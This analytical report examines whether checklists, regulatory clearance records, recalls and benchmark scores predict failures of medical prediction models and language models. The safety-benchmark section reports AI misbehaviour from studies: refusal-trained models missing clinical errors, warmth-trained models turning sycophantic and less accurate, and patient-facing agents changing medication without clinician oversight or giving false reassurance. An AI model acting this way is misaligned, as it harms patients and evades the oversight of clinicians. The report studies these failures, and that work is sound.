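The low-risk group is also small, with only 28 validations. None of them showed a large loss, whereas about 7 would be expected to if large losses were as common among low-risk models as among high-risk ones. This result is encouraging but still compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%, and the uncertainty is greater than that range because some of the validations may concern the same model.

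Reviewers often disagree about which models pass. Two people independently applied PROBAST to the 102 models and gave the same overall verdict 90% of the time. But they rated nearly every model at high risk, so they would have agreed about 85% of the time even if each had handed out their verdicts at random. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.33. They disagreed about roughly 10 models, while only 4 ended up at low risk. They settled these cases in a discussion with a third reviewer, so the final verdicts are probably more reliable than either person's own. *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias*, which drew on 139 reviews, also found low agreement between people using PROBAST.

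Selective labels affect these results too. Nobody had validated the other 826 models in the registry, and researchers had probably chosen to test the more promising ones. If so, the worst of the unvalidated models could have lost far more accuracy than any in the results.

### The brain-injury models

*Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model performance?* (Retel Helmrich, Mikolić and colleagues, 2022) repeats the comparison in another field. It covers 245 validations of 18 models that predict death or serious disability after a moderate or severe brain injury. The 18 models came from only ten papers, and the reviewers gave one verdict per paper.

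| Verdict | Papers | Validations | Median AUC in development | Median AUC at validation | Median change in discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 2 | 139 | 0.78 | 0.80 | +8% |
| Unclear | 2 | 61 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0% |
| High risk | 6 | 45 | 0.86 | 0.79 | −18% |

(The paper's text gives 149 low-risk validations, but only 139 fits the total.)

The change in discrimination was 32 points worse for high-risk models than for low-risk ones (interval 15 to 48) in a regression that accounted for repeated validations of the same model. This is about twice the gap in the cardiovascular study, so the checklist appeared to work even better in a new field.

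But on new patients, the low-risk and high-risk models had almost the same median AUC, 0.80 and 0.79, and the unclear ones had the highest. These medians are not directly comparable, because different models were tested on different patients. The large difference was in the AUC that developers had originally published. The checklist identified the models whose accuracy the developers had overstated, as a risk-of-bias tool should, but it would have done very little to help a hospital find the most accurate model. Overstated accuracy can still do harm, since doctors may rely too heavily on a model they believe has an AUC of 0.86.

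The cardiovascular results may have the same explanation, because they also measure a drop from a published figure. The sixth question on the short form makes this especially likely. Developers who correct for overfitting publish a lower AUC, which has less room to drop even if their model is no better than its rivals.

The brain-injury study also depends heavily on four low-risk models. One came from a 2005 paper led by Hukkelhoven, and the other three are the IMPACT models, from a 2008 paper led by Steyerberg. IMPACT alone accounts for 127 of the 245 validations, so the study largely compares one family of models with all the others. Steyerberg also co-wrote the Hukkelhoven paper and both validation studies, and he was one of the methodologists who discussed which questions to keep in the short form. This does not make the ratings wrong, as two other people did the scoring and a third independently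 checked some of it. But models built by someone who helped set the standard are more likely to meet it, and they may also do well for reasons unrelated to the checklist, such as their developers' experience.

Age could also explain some of the result. Four of the six high-risk papers date from 1985 to 1999, and both low-risk papers came later. Three of those four describe models for intensive-care patients in general, which may do worse on brain injuries simply because they were developed for a broader group. The regression adjusted for whether the development and validation studies had the same design, but not for age or for how similar the patients were. Retel Helmrich and colleagues say they had too few models and too little variation to adjust for more. Their study therefore supports the link between the checklist and lost discrimination, but cannot show that the link would remain after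 adjusting for age.

Neither study measured harm to patients. Calibration is closer to harm than discrimination is, because doctors act on the probability that a model gives them. Among the brain-injury models, the worst overestimate of mortality had a calibration intercept of −1.27, where 0 is ideal. If the error was the same for all patients, about 22% of those given a 50% chance of dying actually died. An error that large could affect treatment decisions and what doctors tell the family. But only 8 of the 18 models had the calibration figures needed for a comparison with the checklist, and Venema and colleagues also left calibration out because papers reported it too rarely and inconsistently.

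### Machine-learning systems and their documentation

The brain-injury results show why reviewers need to distinguish a badly built model from an exaggerated claim about it. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction. It updates the original checklist and covers any prediction model in healthcare, including those based on neural networks. It has 16 questions about the quality of a model's development and 18 about the risk of bias in its evaluation. A badly built model can still have a trustworthy accuracy figure if it was evaluated carefully, and careless evaluation can exaggerate the accuracy of a good model.

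Several of the new questions concern mistakes common in machine learning. One is whether developers avoided data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into the training data and makes the test too easy. Others deal with rare outcomes. Suppose 5% of patients have a disease, and developers discard healthy patients until half of the remaining patients are ill. A model trained on that sample will greatly overestimate the risk for ordinary patients unless the developers adjust its probabilities afterwards, and a test on a similarly altered sample would not reveal the problem.

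Moons and colleagues chose the questions by consensus. Experts voted in three rounds, and a question needed 80% support to be included. Then 26 people met to settle the final version. The paper does not compare the tool's verdicts with how models later performed. Evidence for the original PROBAST does not automatically apply to the update, because the questions have changed and assessors have more discretion. A single "no" need not lead to a bad verdict. This could let more models pass and so make the verdict more informative, but it could also increase disagreement between assessors.

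Only some of these questions would be useful for a language model. Data leakage is a familiar problem, because a model that has seen the test questions during training will score too highly. Events per variable has no clear equivalent for a system that learns from trillions of tokens and has no single outcome to predict. Above all, the checklist concerns errors in estimating a probability. A coding agent that deletes a database has made a different kind of error, and even a perfect answer to the question about missing data would barely help predict it.

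Checking documentation takes even less work than checking development methods. Developers of AI systems often publish a model card, a short document that describes a model's purpose, training and test results. The two validation studies offer a little evidence on whether gaps in documentation predict poor performance, because reviewers rated a model "unclear" when its paper left out information they needed. In the cardiovascular study, unclear models had a median change in discrimination of −13.3%, about as bad as high-risk models, but this came from only 6 validations. In the brain-injury study, the median change was zero, although unclear models were 13 points below low-risk ones in the regression. These results are too limited and inconsistent to support a rule about missing information, let alone one about model cards.

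*Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a way to score how completely a paper reports a prediction model, to compare fields and encourage better reporting. To test whether such a score predicts failure, researchers would have to record it before release and then count failures among systems of similar size and date. They would have to repeat the test once regulators or buyers started to reward high scores. Developers can add detail to a model card without changing the model, so the score could quickly stop distinguishing careful developers from careless ones.

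## Clinical testing before clearance and later recalls of medical AI

Checklist ratings rely on developers' accounts of how they built a model. Clinical testing is more direct because developers run the finished product on patients, or on past patients' scans and records, and check its answers. Many AI products reach American hospitals with no reported clinical test, and manufacturers later recall some of them. Researchers can use recall records to see whether the lack of a reported test predicts recalls, and whether it predicts them better than basic facts about the product and its maker.

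### Clearance by likeness to an earlier device

Nearly all medical AI reaches the US market through the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 510(k) pathway. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. It does not have to test the device on patients, and the maker of the predicate may not have done so either. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 AI devices, of which 668 took the 510(k) route and 3 went through premarket approval, the much stricter pathway for high-risk devices. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes how small differences between each device and its predicate can accumulate over repeated clearances.

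A recalled product can stay on the market, because US rules define a recall as a firm's removal or correction of a product that the FDA considers to break the law, as Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*. Firms start almost all recalls themselves, and the FDA rarely orders one. The most serious category, Class I, covers faults that are highly likely to harm someone's health or kill them.

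### Two studies of largely the same devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), many of them more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Part of that excess is probably because most AI devices are new, and a device cleared in 2023 has had no time for a late recall.

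The share of devices that remained free of recalls was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. A device's risk of a first recall was therefore 3.4% in the first year, about 1.6% a year over the next two, and about 0.9% a year over the two after that. Withdrawing faulty products would make the rate fall like this even if no product improved.

Lee and colleagues used each device's FDA summary to classify its clinical evidence as none, a test on existing data, or a prospective trial, which follows new patients. They then estimated how the odds of a recall (the probability of a recall divided by the probability of no recall) varied with the evidence, the type of maker, the medical specialty and the year of clearance. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of those with some (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times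 the odds of those from private ones (2.4 to 14.6). Prospective trials had no visible advantage over tests on existing data. Among recalled devices, those with prospective trials averaged 2.0 recalls each, those tested on existing data 1.9, and those with no validation 3.4.

The regression adjusted for clearance year only by splitting devices into those cleared before 2020 and those cleared later. Lee and colleagues do not report the effect of that split, so their results cannot show whether clinical evidence predicts recalls better than age does.

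Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, 43 of which (4.8%) had been recalled by August 2024. Both teams took their devices from the FDA's public list, so the second study is mostly another analysis of the same products, with a somewhat different recall count. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of the 218 devices without a clinical study, 2.6% of the 505 with one, and 7.2% of the 180 with this information missing. Even a reported study could be hard to judge, since *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which supplied the recall data, found details of the study design for only 4 of the 13 recalled devices that had a clinical study.

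The threefold gap shrank after adjustment. Ren, Zheng and colleagues estimated hazard ratios, which compare how quickly recalls occur in two groups over time. The ratio for missing information was 1.39 (interval 0.84 to 3.52), so the data are compatible with no difference. The researchers still counted this as increased risk because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. The ratio for software combined with hardware, such as an AI function inside a scanner, was 4.45 compared with standalone software (interval 1.92 to 10.66).

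In the paper's model, hardware predicted recalls more strongly than clinical testing did. For a typical radiology machine with no reported problems, the predicted first-year recall risk is 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. Dividing the underlying rates by 4.45 gives about 0.8% and 1.1% for otherwise identical standalone software. By these estimates, which have wide margins of error, software without a clinical study is less likely to be recalled than a machine with one.

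### Why a bigger ratio does not mean a better predictor

In both studies, a simple characteristic of the maker or product was more strongly associated with recalls than clinical evidence was. But odds ratios and hazard ratios don't show how well a characteristic identifies the devices that will fail, because they don't account for how common it is. The table below uses the published counts from Ren, Zheng and colleagues, without adjusting for other factors.

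| Fact about the device | Devices | Recalled | Odds ratio | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes inside the body | 6 | 2 (33%) | 10.4 | 5% | 99.5% | 0.52 |
| Combines software with hardware | 239 | 29 (12%) | 6.4 | 67% | 76% | 0.72 |
| Maker may report malfunctions in batches | 552 | 37 (7%) | 4.1 | 86% | 40% | 0.63 |
| Clinical study absent or information missing | 398 | 30 (8%) | 3.1 | 70% | 57% | 0.63 |

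Implants have by far the largest odds ratio but are almost useless for flagging recalls, because there are only six implants and 41 of the 43 recalled devices were not implants. The bottom two rows have different odds ratios but the same AUC. Hardware predicts recalls better than missing clinical evidence does, with an AUC of 0.72 versus 0.63, though with only 43 recalls either figure could easily be off by 0.07.

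The adjusted ratio of 1.39 may understate how useful clinical evidence is before release, because Ren, Zheng and colleagues also adjusted for problems reported after release. Of the 77 devices with a report in a US database or a safety notice in a European one, 21 (27%) were recalled, compared with 22 of the other 826 (2.7%). These reports aren't available before release, and a safety notice may describe the same fault as the recall. If untested devices are more likely to cause problems, and those problems lead to recalls, adjusting for the problems removes part of the link between missing testing and recalls that a regulator wants to use for prediction. The statistical method also pulls weak effects towards zero.

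Other omissions could have exaggerated the importance of clinical evidence. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, and Ren, Zheng and colleagues did not adjust for whether the maker was publicly traded. These factors probably overlap, since large listed companies make many scanners. If those companies also get new scanner functions cleared without clinical studies, part of the odds ratio of 2.8 is due to the scanners. Neither paper includes maker, hardware and clearance year in one model, so neither can show how much clinical evidence adds beyond those factors.

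### What a recall measures

The reasons for recalls that Lin and colleagues list vary widely. One product had low sensitivity, which delayed diagnoses, and another might bring up the wrong patient when a doctor compared scans. A test of the AI's accuracy would probably not have caught the problems with other products, such as short battery life, a probe handle that might crack, or grease that left marks on head scans. Lin and colleagues recorded patient harm for only 4 of the 40 recalled devices, and some of those entries describe only possible harm.

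Hardware has more parts that can break, which may explain much of its higher recall rate. But among 162 recalls of AI devices, Chen and colleagues found that manufacturers blamed software design for 42%, and 23% were still under investigation.

Recalls, like incident reports, depend on how many people use a product. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the study by Lee and colleagues but accounted for 92% of the recalls and 99% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products faster. But these companies probably also sell more units, and the regression counts a product as one device whether it is installed in ten hospitals or a thousand. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* similarly found that, among medical devices of all kinds, product categories with many Class II recalls (the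 middle level of severity) generally contained more devices and drew more complaints.

Recalls also depend on a company's willingness to report problems, because they are mostly voluntary. A large manufacturer with a compliance department might announce a recall for a problem that a start-up would fix with an unannounced software update. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their data exclude updates not labelled as recalls. If small software companies often fix problems this way, being a listed company or selling hardware would predict recalls without predicting failures.

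Recall rates can make careful testing look harmful when riskier devices get more of it. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* compared devices that went through premarket approval with those that took the easier 510(k) route. The more heavily tested premarket approval group had a hazard ratio of 2.74 for any recall and 7.30 for a Class I recall, probably because the FDA reserves premarket approval for products that are more dangerous to begin with. Recall rates could also hide a real benefit of clinical testing among AI devices if reviewers ask for studies mainly when a product worries them. Neither of the AI recall studies gives separate results for Class I recalls, which are the closest to severe failure.

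### The record of earlier devices

A regulator can also check the predicate's recall history before clearing a new device. *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, a 2023 study led by Alexander Everhart, covered 35,176 devices of all kinds cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, manufacturers had recalled 4,007 of them (11.4%). The probability of a recall was 9.3 percentage points higher (interval 2.8 to 15.8) for devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls than for those whose predicates had none. But only about 280 devices (0.8%) cited predicates with that many recalls. Even if manufacturers recalled a fifth of these, they would make up fewer than 60 of the 4,007 recalled devices.

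The age of the predicate made little difference to the probability of a recall, which fell by 0.8 percentage points when the newest predicate was one standard deviation older. The University of Minnesota's *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* suggests that people may know less about the faults of newer predicates.

The link was stronger for the most serious recalls. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) found that devices authorised on the basis of a predicate with a Class I recall had 6.4 times the risk of a later Class I recall, compared with matched devices (interval 3.6 to 11.4). But Class I recalls are rare. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* puts the chance of one within nine years at 0.9% for 510(k) devices. Multiplying this by 6.4 gives about 6%, so about 94 of every 100 devices with such a predicate would have no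 Class I recall in that time. A 6% risk would justify asking the makers of these devices for more evidence, but probably not refusing them all.

Neither predicate study analyzed AI devices separately, and a predicate's record may be weak evidence about an algorithm that the predicate did not contain. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) found that more than a third of the AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 originated from devices without AI. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 50 of the 141 primary predicates for AI devices cleared in 2024 were not AI-based.

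In the preprint *PROACTIVE-AI*, Grasel, Gorre and El Naqa (2026) tried to predict recalls of AI devices from facts known at clearance, including the number of predicates, the maker and the clinical testing. They report an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for hardware alone. There are good reasons to doubt this result. The test set contained only 12 recalled devices, of which the model identified 10. The records of recalled and non-recalled devices came in different formats, and the team used a language model to fill in missing values, mostly for the recalled ones. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise which dataset a record came from. The team also split the devices at random, whereas a real forecast would train on older devices and predict recalls of newer ones. In their model, fewer predicates meant more recalls, the opposite of what Everhart's team found.

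### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Independent researchers, rather than a recall, later showed that it worked poorly at many of them.

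Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites for its sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three independent studies and found an AUC of 0.65 (interval 0.61 to 0.70). By the measure Venema and colleagues used for cardiovascular models, the model lost 42% to 55% of its advantage over guessing, compared with a median loss of 11.7% for their high-risk models. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range across hospitals from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. In an evaluation cited in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients, so a patient with sepsis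 was less than twice as likely to trigger an alert as the average patient.

One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model could be credited with detecting cases that the doctor had found first.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on the same patients, across 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the second's from 0.82 to 0.92, and the second did better at every site. Epic's own figures for the second version, 0.83 to 0.86, were about right this time.

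A hospital that chose by release date alone would have picked the better version. But it would not have known how well that version would work on its own patients, even though Epic's new model had been tuned on each site's past records.

| Health system | AUC of second version | Score cutoff that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded from the test |
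|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's cutoff of 37, it would have missed more than 40% of the sepsis cases in the test. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time. If those patients count as missed, the share of cases caught at Michigan falls from 60% to 42% (last column).

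### What a few weeks of local testing would show

A hospital can learn most of this from a silent trial, in which the model scores real patients but nobody sees the alerts. Staff later check whether the scores predicted which patients developed sepsis.

Such a trial can be short. Suppose the first version's true AUC at a hospital was 0.65. After 100 sepsis cases, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.59 to 0.71, which lies entirely below the range Epic claimed. At the rates Wong and colleagues recorded, Michigan would have reached 100 cases in about 9 days, and Oregon and MetroHealth in about three weeks. At the site where the first version scored 0.84, the same trial would have correctly supported Epic's claim.

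A silent trial can also test whether the model identifies patients before their doctors do. To check this, Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The second version's AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, while the first version's fell more.

This comparison is harder once the alerts are live, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a culture, which are both part of the study's definition of sepsis. The alert could then help create the case it seems to have predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though the rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch. They could not test both versions silently because the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

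A silent trial lasting a few weeks cannot show whether alerts save lives, because it does not change anyone's treatment. It would also include few deaths, about ten in 100 cases, since roughly one in ten of the patients with sepsis died in hospital. Hospitals would need a longer trial that compared patients treated with and without the alerts. Trials that measure outcomes such as survival are very rare for medical AI. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials for only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025, and only 3 of those trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness.

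## Benchmark scores and short behavioural tests

Developers can test a language model before it has any users, usually with a safety benchmark. The developer sends the model a fixed list of prompts, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. A grader, which is often another language model, marks each reply, and the average mark is the model's score.

That score can forecast severe failures only if the grader judges the replies correctly and the prompts are hard enough for models to score differently. The prompts must also measure the same tendency, or the average will hide differences between prompts. That tendency must carry over to real conversations, where the model has no cue that someone is testing it, and the benchmark must count some failures that could do serious harm.

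HELM Safety, a Stanford University project, combines five benchmarks into one score. Four of them contain requests that a safe model should refuse. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these four measure a single tendency to refuse, using the results HELM had published for 81 models by June 2026. Two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, had graded every reply on a five-point scale. Stewart and colleagues counted a reply as a pass only if both gave it full marks, so a reply could fail because one judge found a fault far less serious than helping with an attack.

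### Prompts that almost every model passes

On three of the four benchmarks, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%. Almost every model passed almost every prompt, which gives little basis for ranking them. Suppose three models answer ten prompts and all pass the first eight. Model A also passes the last two, B passes one of them and C passes neither, so they score 100%, 90% and 80%. Dropping the first eight prompts would change the scores to 100%, 50% and 0% but leave the order the same, so the ranking depends entirely on the last two. If B and C had passed those as well, all three models would score 100%, and the scores would predict any later failure with an AUC of 0.5, however differently the models behaved in use.

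The example also shows how a developer can shorten a benchmark. Dropping the eight prompts that every model passes saves 80% of the work and doesn't change the models' ranking. But the shortened test would miss a new model's failure on any of the dropped prompts, so those prompts can still serve as a minimum requirement for new models.

Shortening a test also lowers its precision. If a model passes 70% of 100 prompts, a standard 95% interval for its true pass rate runs from 61% to 79%. With 400 prompts, the interval is 65% to 75%. A hundred well-chosen prompts can distinguish a careful model from a careless one, but they can't reliably distinguish two models whose pass rates differ by five points.

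### What a HarmBench score measures

The fourth benchmark, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 67%, which left enough variation to study. Stewart and colleagues analysed its three types of prompt: 199 direct requests for something harmful, 99 requests set in a longer scenario, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that predicts each answer separately:

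probability that model *i* passes prompt *j* = σ(*a*ⱼ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the model's tendency to refuse, *b*ⱼ is the difficulty of the prompt, and *a*ⱼ is how sharply the prompt separates models. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 50%. If *a* is 2, a model one unit above the prompt's difficulty passes 88% of the time and one a unit below passes 12%. If *a* is 0.2, those figures are 55% and 45%, so the result barely distinguishes the two models. In versions with several dimensions, each model has more than one θ.

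Stewart and colleagues hid a random fifth of the answers, fitted each version to the rest, and predicted the hidden ones. They repeated this with five different splits. They measured error by log loss, which is low when a forecast gives a high probability to the actual outcome. The last column below converts log loss into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the forecasts gave to the actual outcome.

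| Version | Log loss | Probability given to the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| The same 67% forecast for every answer | 0.63 | 53% |
| One tendency, best version | 0.322 | 72% |
| One tendency for each type of prompt | 0.258 | 77% |
| One tendency for each of seven subjects, such as cybercrime | 0.255 | 77% |

(The first row is a calculation from the pass rate.)

One tendency predicts much of what models do, and three predict noticeably more. The paper reports a log loss of 0.470 for another version with one tendency, but this probably reflects a poor fit more than the lack of extra tendencies, because an even simpler version scored 0.330. Using the 0.470 for comparison would make the advantage of three tendencies look far larger.

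Much of the separation between the tendencies comes from copyright requests. The tendencies to refuse direct requests and requests set in a scenario correlated at 0.785 with each other, but at only 0.451 and 0.603, respectively, with the tendency to refuse copyright requests. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing copyrighted text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training. When they removed the copyright prompts, two tendencies still predicted better than one, but reduced the log loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. A single score is therefore less misleading for requests to do something dangerous than the full results imply.

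The total can still mislead. Suppose three quarters of a test's prompts are harmful requests and the rest are copyright ones. One model passes 90% of the harmful requests and 30% of the copyright ones, while another passes 70% and 90%. Both score 75% overall, yet the second fails three times as many harmful requests. A regulator worried about severe failures would do better to ignore the total and read the scores for each type of prompt.

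In the audit, whether anyone can download a model predicts a good part of its HarmBench score without any testing. Models available only through the developer's service averaged 78%, against 51% for downloadable ones. The developer's name also predicted some individual answers. OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated tendency to refuse differed on 13 of the 398 prompts, but on only 1 when Stewart and colleagues matched them separately for each type of prompt. The audit covered 21 OpenAI models and 11 from Anthropic, too few to rule out real differences between the companies.

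Predicting individual answers could eventually save developers a lot of testing. A new model might answer a few dozen prompts, and the formula would estimate its performance on the rest. In the audit, though, every hidden answer came from a model whose other answers were known, and other models had answered the same prompt. A real user's request has no record of other models' answers, and the audit did not compare scores with behaviour in use.

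### Harmful medical recommendations

Refusing a request is sometimes the unsafe choice. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) criticises safety tests that equate safety with refusal, and cites earlier work in which models trained to refuse often failed to notice factual errors in clinical documents. A model can also harm a patient by leaving out an urgent test.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, counted both harmful recommendations and harmful omissions. They took 100 cases in which a primary-care doctor had written to a specialist about a real patient, ten from each of ten specialties. For each case they listed possible actions, such as ordering a scan or starting a drug, 4,249 in all. A panel of 29 doctors rated how much harm each action, or its omission, would do. An error counted as severe only if all the raters of that action agreed.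 The study did not count harmful advice that was not on the list.

The team then asked 31 language models what to do in each case. The worst model made at least one severe error in 22.2% of cases and the best in about 9%. Missing actions accounted for 76.6% of severe errors. For comparison, Wu and colleagues scored an imaginary adviser that always recommends only reassurance. It made a severe error in about 29% of cases, more than any model. However, the worst models made more severe errors in total, about 40 to the adviser's 29, because they made several in the same case.

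This study is the most direct comparison of benchmarks and simple proxies in language models. Its main outcome, the Safety score, combines mild, moderate and severe errors.

| What is known about the model | Link with the Safety score |
|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions | Correlation of 0.61 |
| LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers | Correlation of 0.64 |
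| MedQA (medical exam questions), ARC-AGI (visual puzzles), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | No significant correlation |
| Months since release | Not significant |
| Size, in three bands | Not significant |
| Whether it reasons at length before answering | Not significant |

The two benchmarks that correlated with safety are general tests with no special connection to medicine. GPQA-Diamond scores had a correlation of 0.61 with safety. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, this means that the higher-scoring of two models is the safer one about 71% of the time. Even if all 31 models had published GPQA-Diamond scores, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would be about 0.33 to 0.79.

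The study was unlikely to detect an effect of size or age, because all but one of the models were less than about a year old and the size bands were rough (up to 50 billion parameters, 50 to 100 billion, and more than 100 billion). The study is therefore weak evidence on whether a model from 2025 gives safer advice than one from 2022. But a hospital usually chooses among current models, whose Safety scores ranged from 46% to 70%, and neither size nor age helped much in predicting those scores. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest Safety score, while its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was only average among models from companies other than OpenAI. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheaper version of 2.5 Pro, was among the models with the fewest severe errors.

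Wu and colleagues did not put benchmark scores, size and age into one regression, so they did not measure how much benchmark scores improve predictions based on size and age. If size and age had no link with safety, they could not account for the correlation between safety and GPQA-Diamond scores. But with only 31 models, a moderate link could exist without being statistically significant. The regression also leaves out training compute, which Ren and colleagues found to correlate closely with many safety scores.

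The Safety score is also an imperfect measure of severe harm. In each case, a mild error costs 1 point, a moderate one 5 and a severe one 25, up to a maximum of 25:

Safety for one case = 1 − min(25, mild + 5 × moderate + 25 × severe) / 25

One severe error reduces a case's score to zero, and so do five moderate ones. The safest models lost about 30 percentage points but made severe errors in only about 9% of cases, so roughly 20 of those points came from mild and moderate errors. A benchmark could therefore correlate with Safety and still predict severe errors poorly.

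The instructions given to a model also affected how safe its advice was. Wu and colleagues used one prompt that told models to avoid harm at all costs and to recommend no more than five actions unless necessary, and another that told them to maximise benefit and minimise harm. Encouraging more recommendations made GPT-5's advice safer, because it had been leaving out important actions, but made Gemini 2.5 Flash's advice less safe. A hospital that writes its own instructions could therefore get a different failure rate from the published one, even with the same model. NOHARM also measures written advice on cases from one medical centre. In practice, a doctor might catch a dangerous recommendation or accept it because the model is usually right.

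Some tests put models in longer exchanges. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which tests patient-facing AI agents, found clinical safety pass rates from 56% to 99%. The failures included changing medication without a clinician's oversight and giving false reassurance that could delay care. The paper argues that developers have to look for such failures in realistic interactions because tests of a model's separate abilities don't reveal them. It also notes that some of these failures correlate with ability, so a capability score may still be partly informative.

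### Models trained to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, compared five models, ranging from one with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, with versions trained to be warmer. The two versions of each model had the same size and almost the same training compute but behaved differently. They rewrote, in a warmer style but with the same content, chatbot replies from real conversations with people, and trained each model on the result. They then gave both versions the same questions.

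| Test | What happened after warmth training |
|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | Error rate rose 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Error rate rose 8.4 points |
| Disinfo (conspiracy theories) | Error rate rose 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | Error rate rose 4.9 points |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | Little change, except that the smallest model scored 8.6 points lower |
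| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Little change |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | Refusal rates stayed similar |

A regulator who looked only at parameter count or the original model's release date would have made the same forecast for both versions. For most of the models, so would a regulator who relied on MMLU, GSM8K and AdvBench. The first four tests did distinguish the two versions, which is good evidence that a behavioural test can detect something that size and age cannot.

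The extra errors seem to come from the warmth. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models'. Warm models also gave shorter answers, but controlling for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

Small additions to a question made the problem easier to see. When the user also expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original versions grew to 11.9 points. When the user stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm versions made 11 points more errors. A developer could easily add sentences like these to an existing benchmark, which would bring it closer to how people write when they turn to a chatbot for support.

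Ibrahim and colleagues found the errors with question sets that any developer could have run before release, including the standard benchmark MedQA, so the problem was the choice of benchmarks. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which cites an earlier version of this study as a sign that some harms appear only once people use a system. The Safety Report also gives the increase in errors as 10 to 30 points, which matches the paper's abstract but is larger than the average of 7.4 points on plain questions. The study didn't count any harm to users, and while wrong medical advice could readily cause serious harm, a wrong answer to a trivia question rarely would.

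The Safety Report also cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous replies across more than 300,000 real interactions. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) appears to describe the same study, with 306,965 interactions, and places it before the system's release. In the first stage, clinicians talked to the system and flagged safety concerns. If both accounts describe the same study, testers found the unsafe replies before patients could receive them. That would support large, realistic tests and weaken the claim that such failures appear only in deployment.

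*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* reports that safety improved over four successive versions of the system, and concludes that thorough validation can ensure safety. The improvement alone can't establish this, because a system will do better with the same kind of testers once developers fix the faults those testers flag, even if faults that patients would run into remain. Checking for this would require comparing the rate of unsafe replies in the last round of testing with the rate after release.

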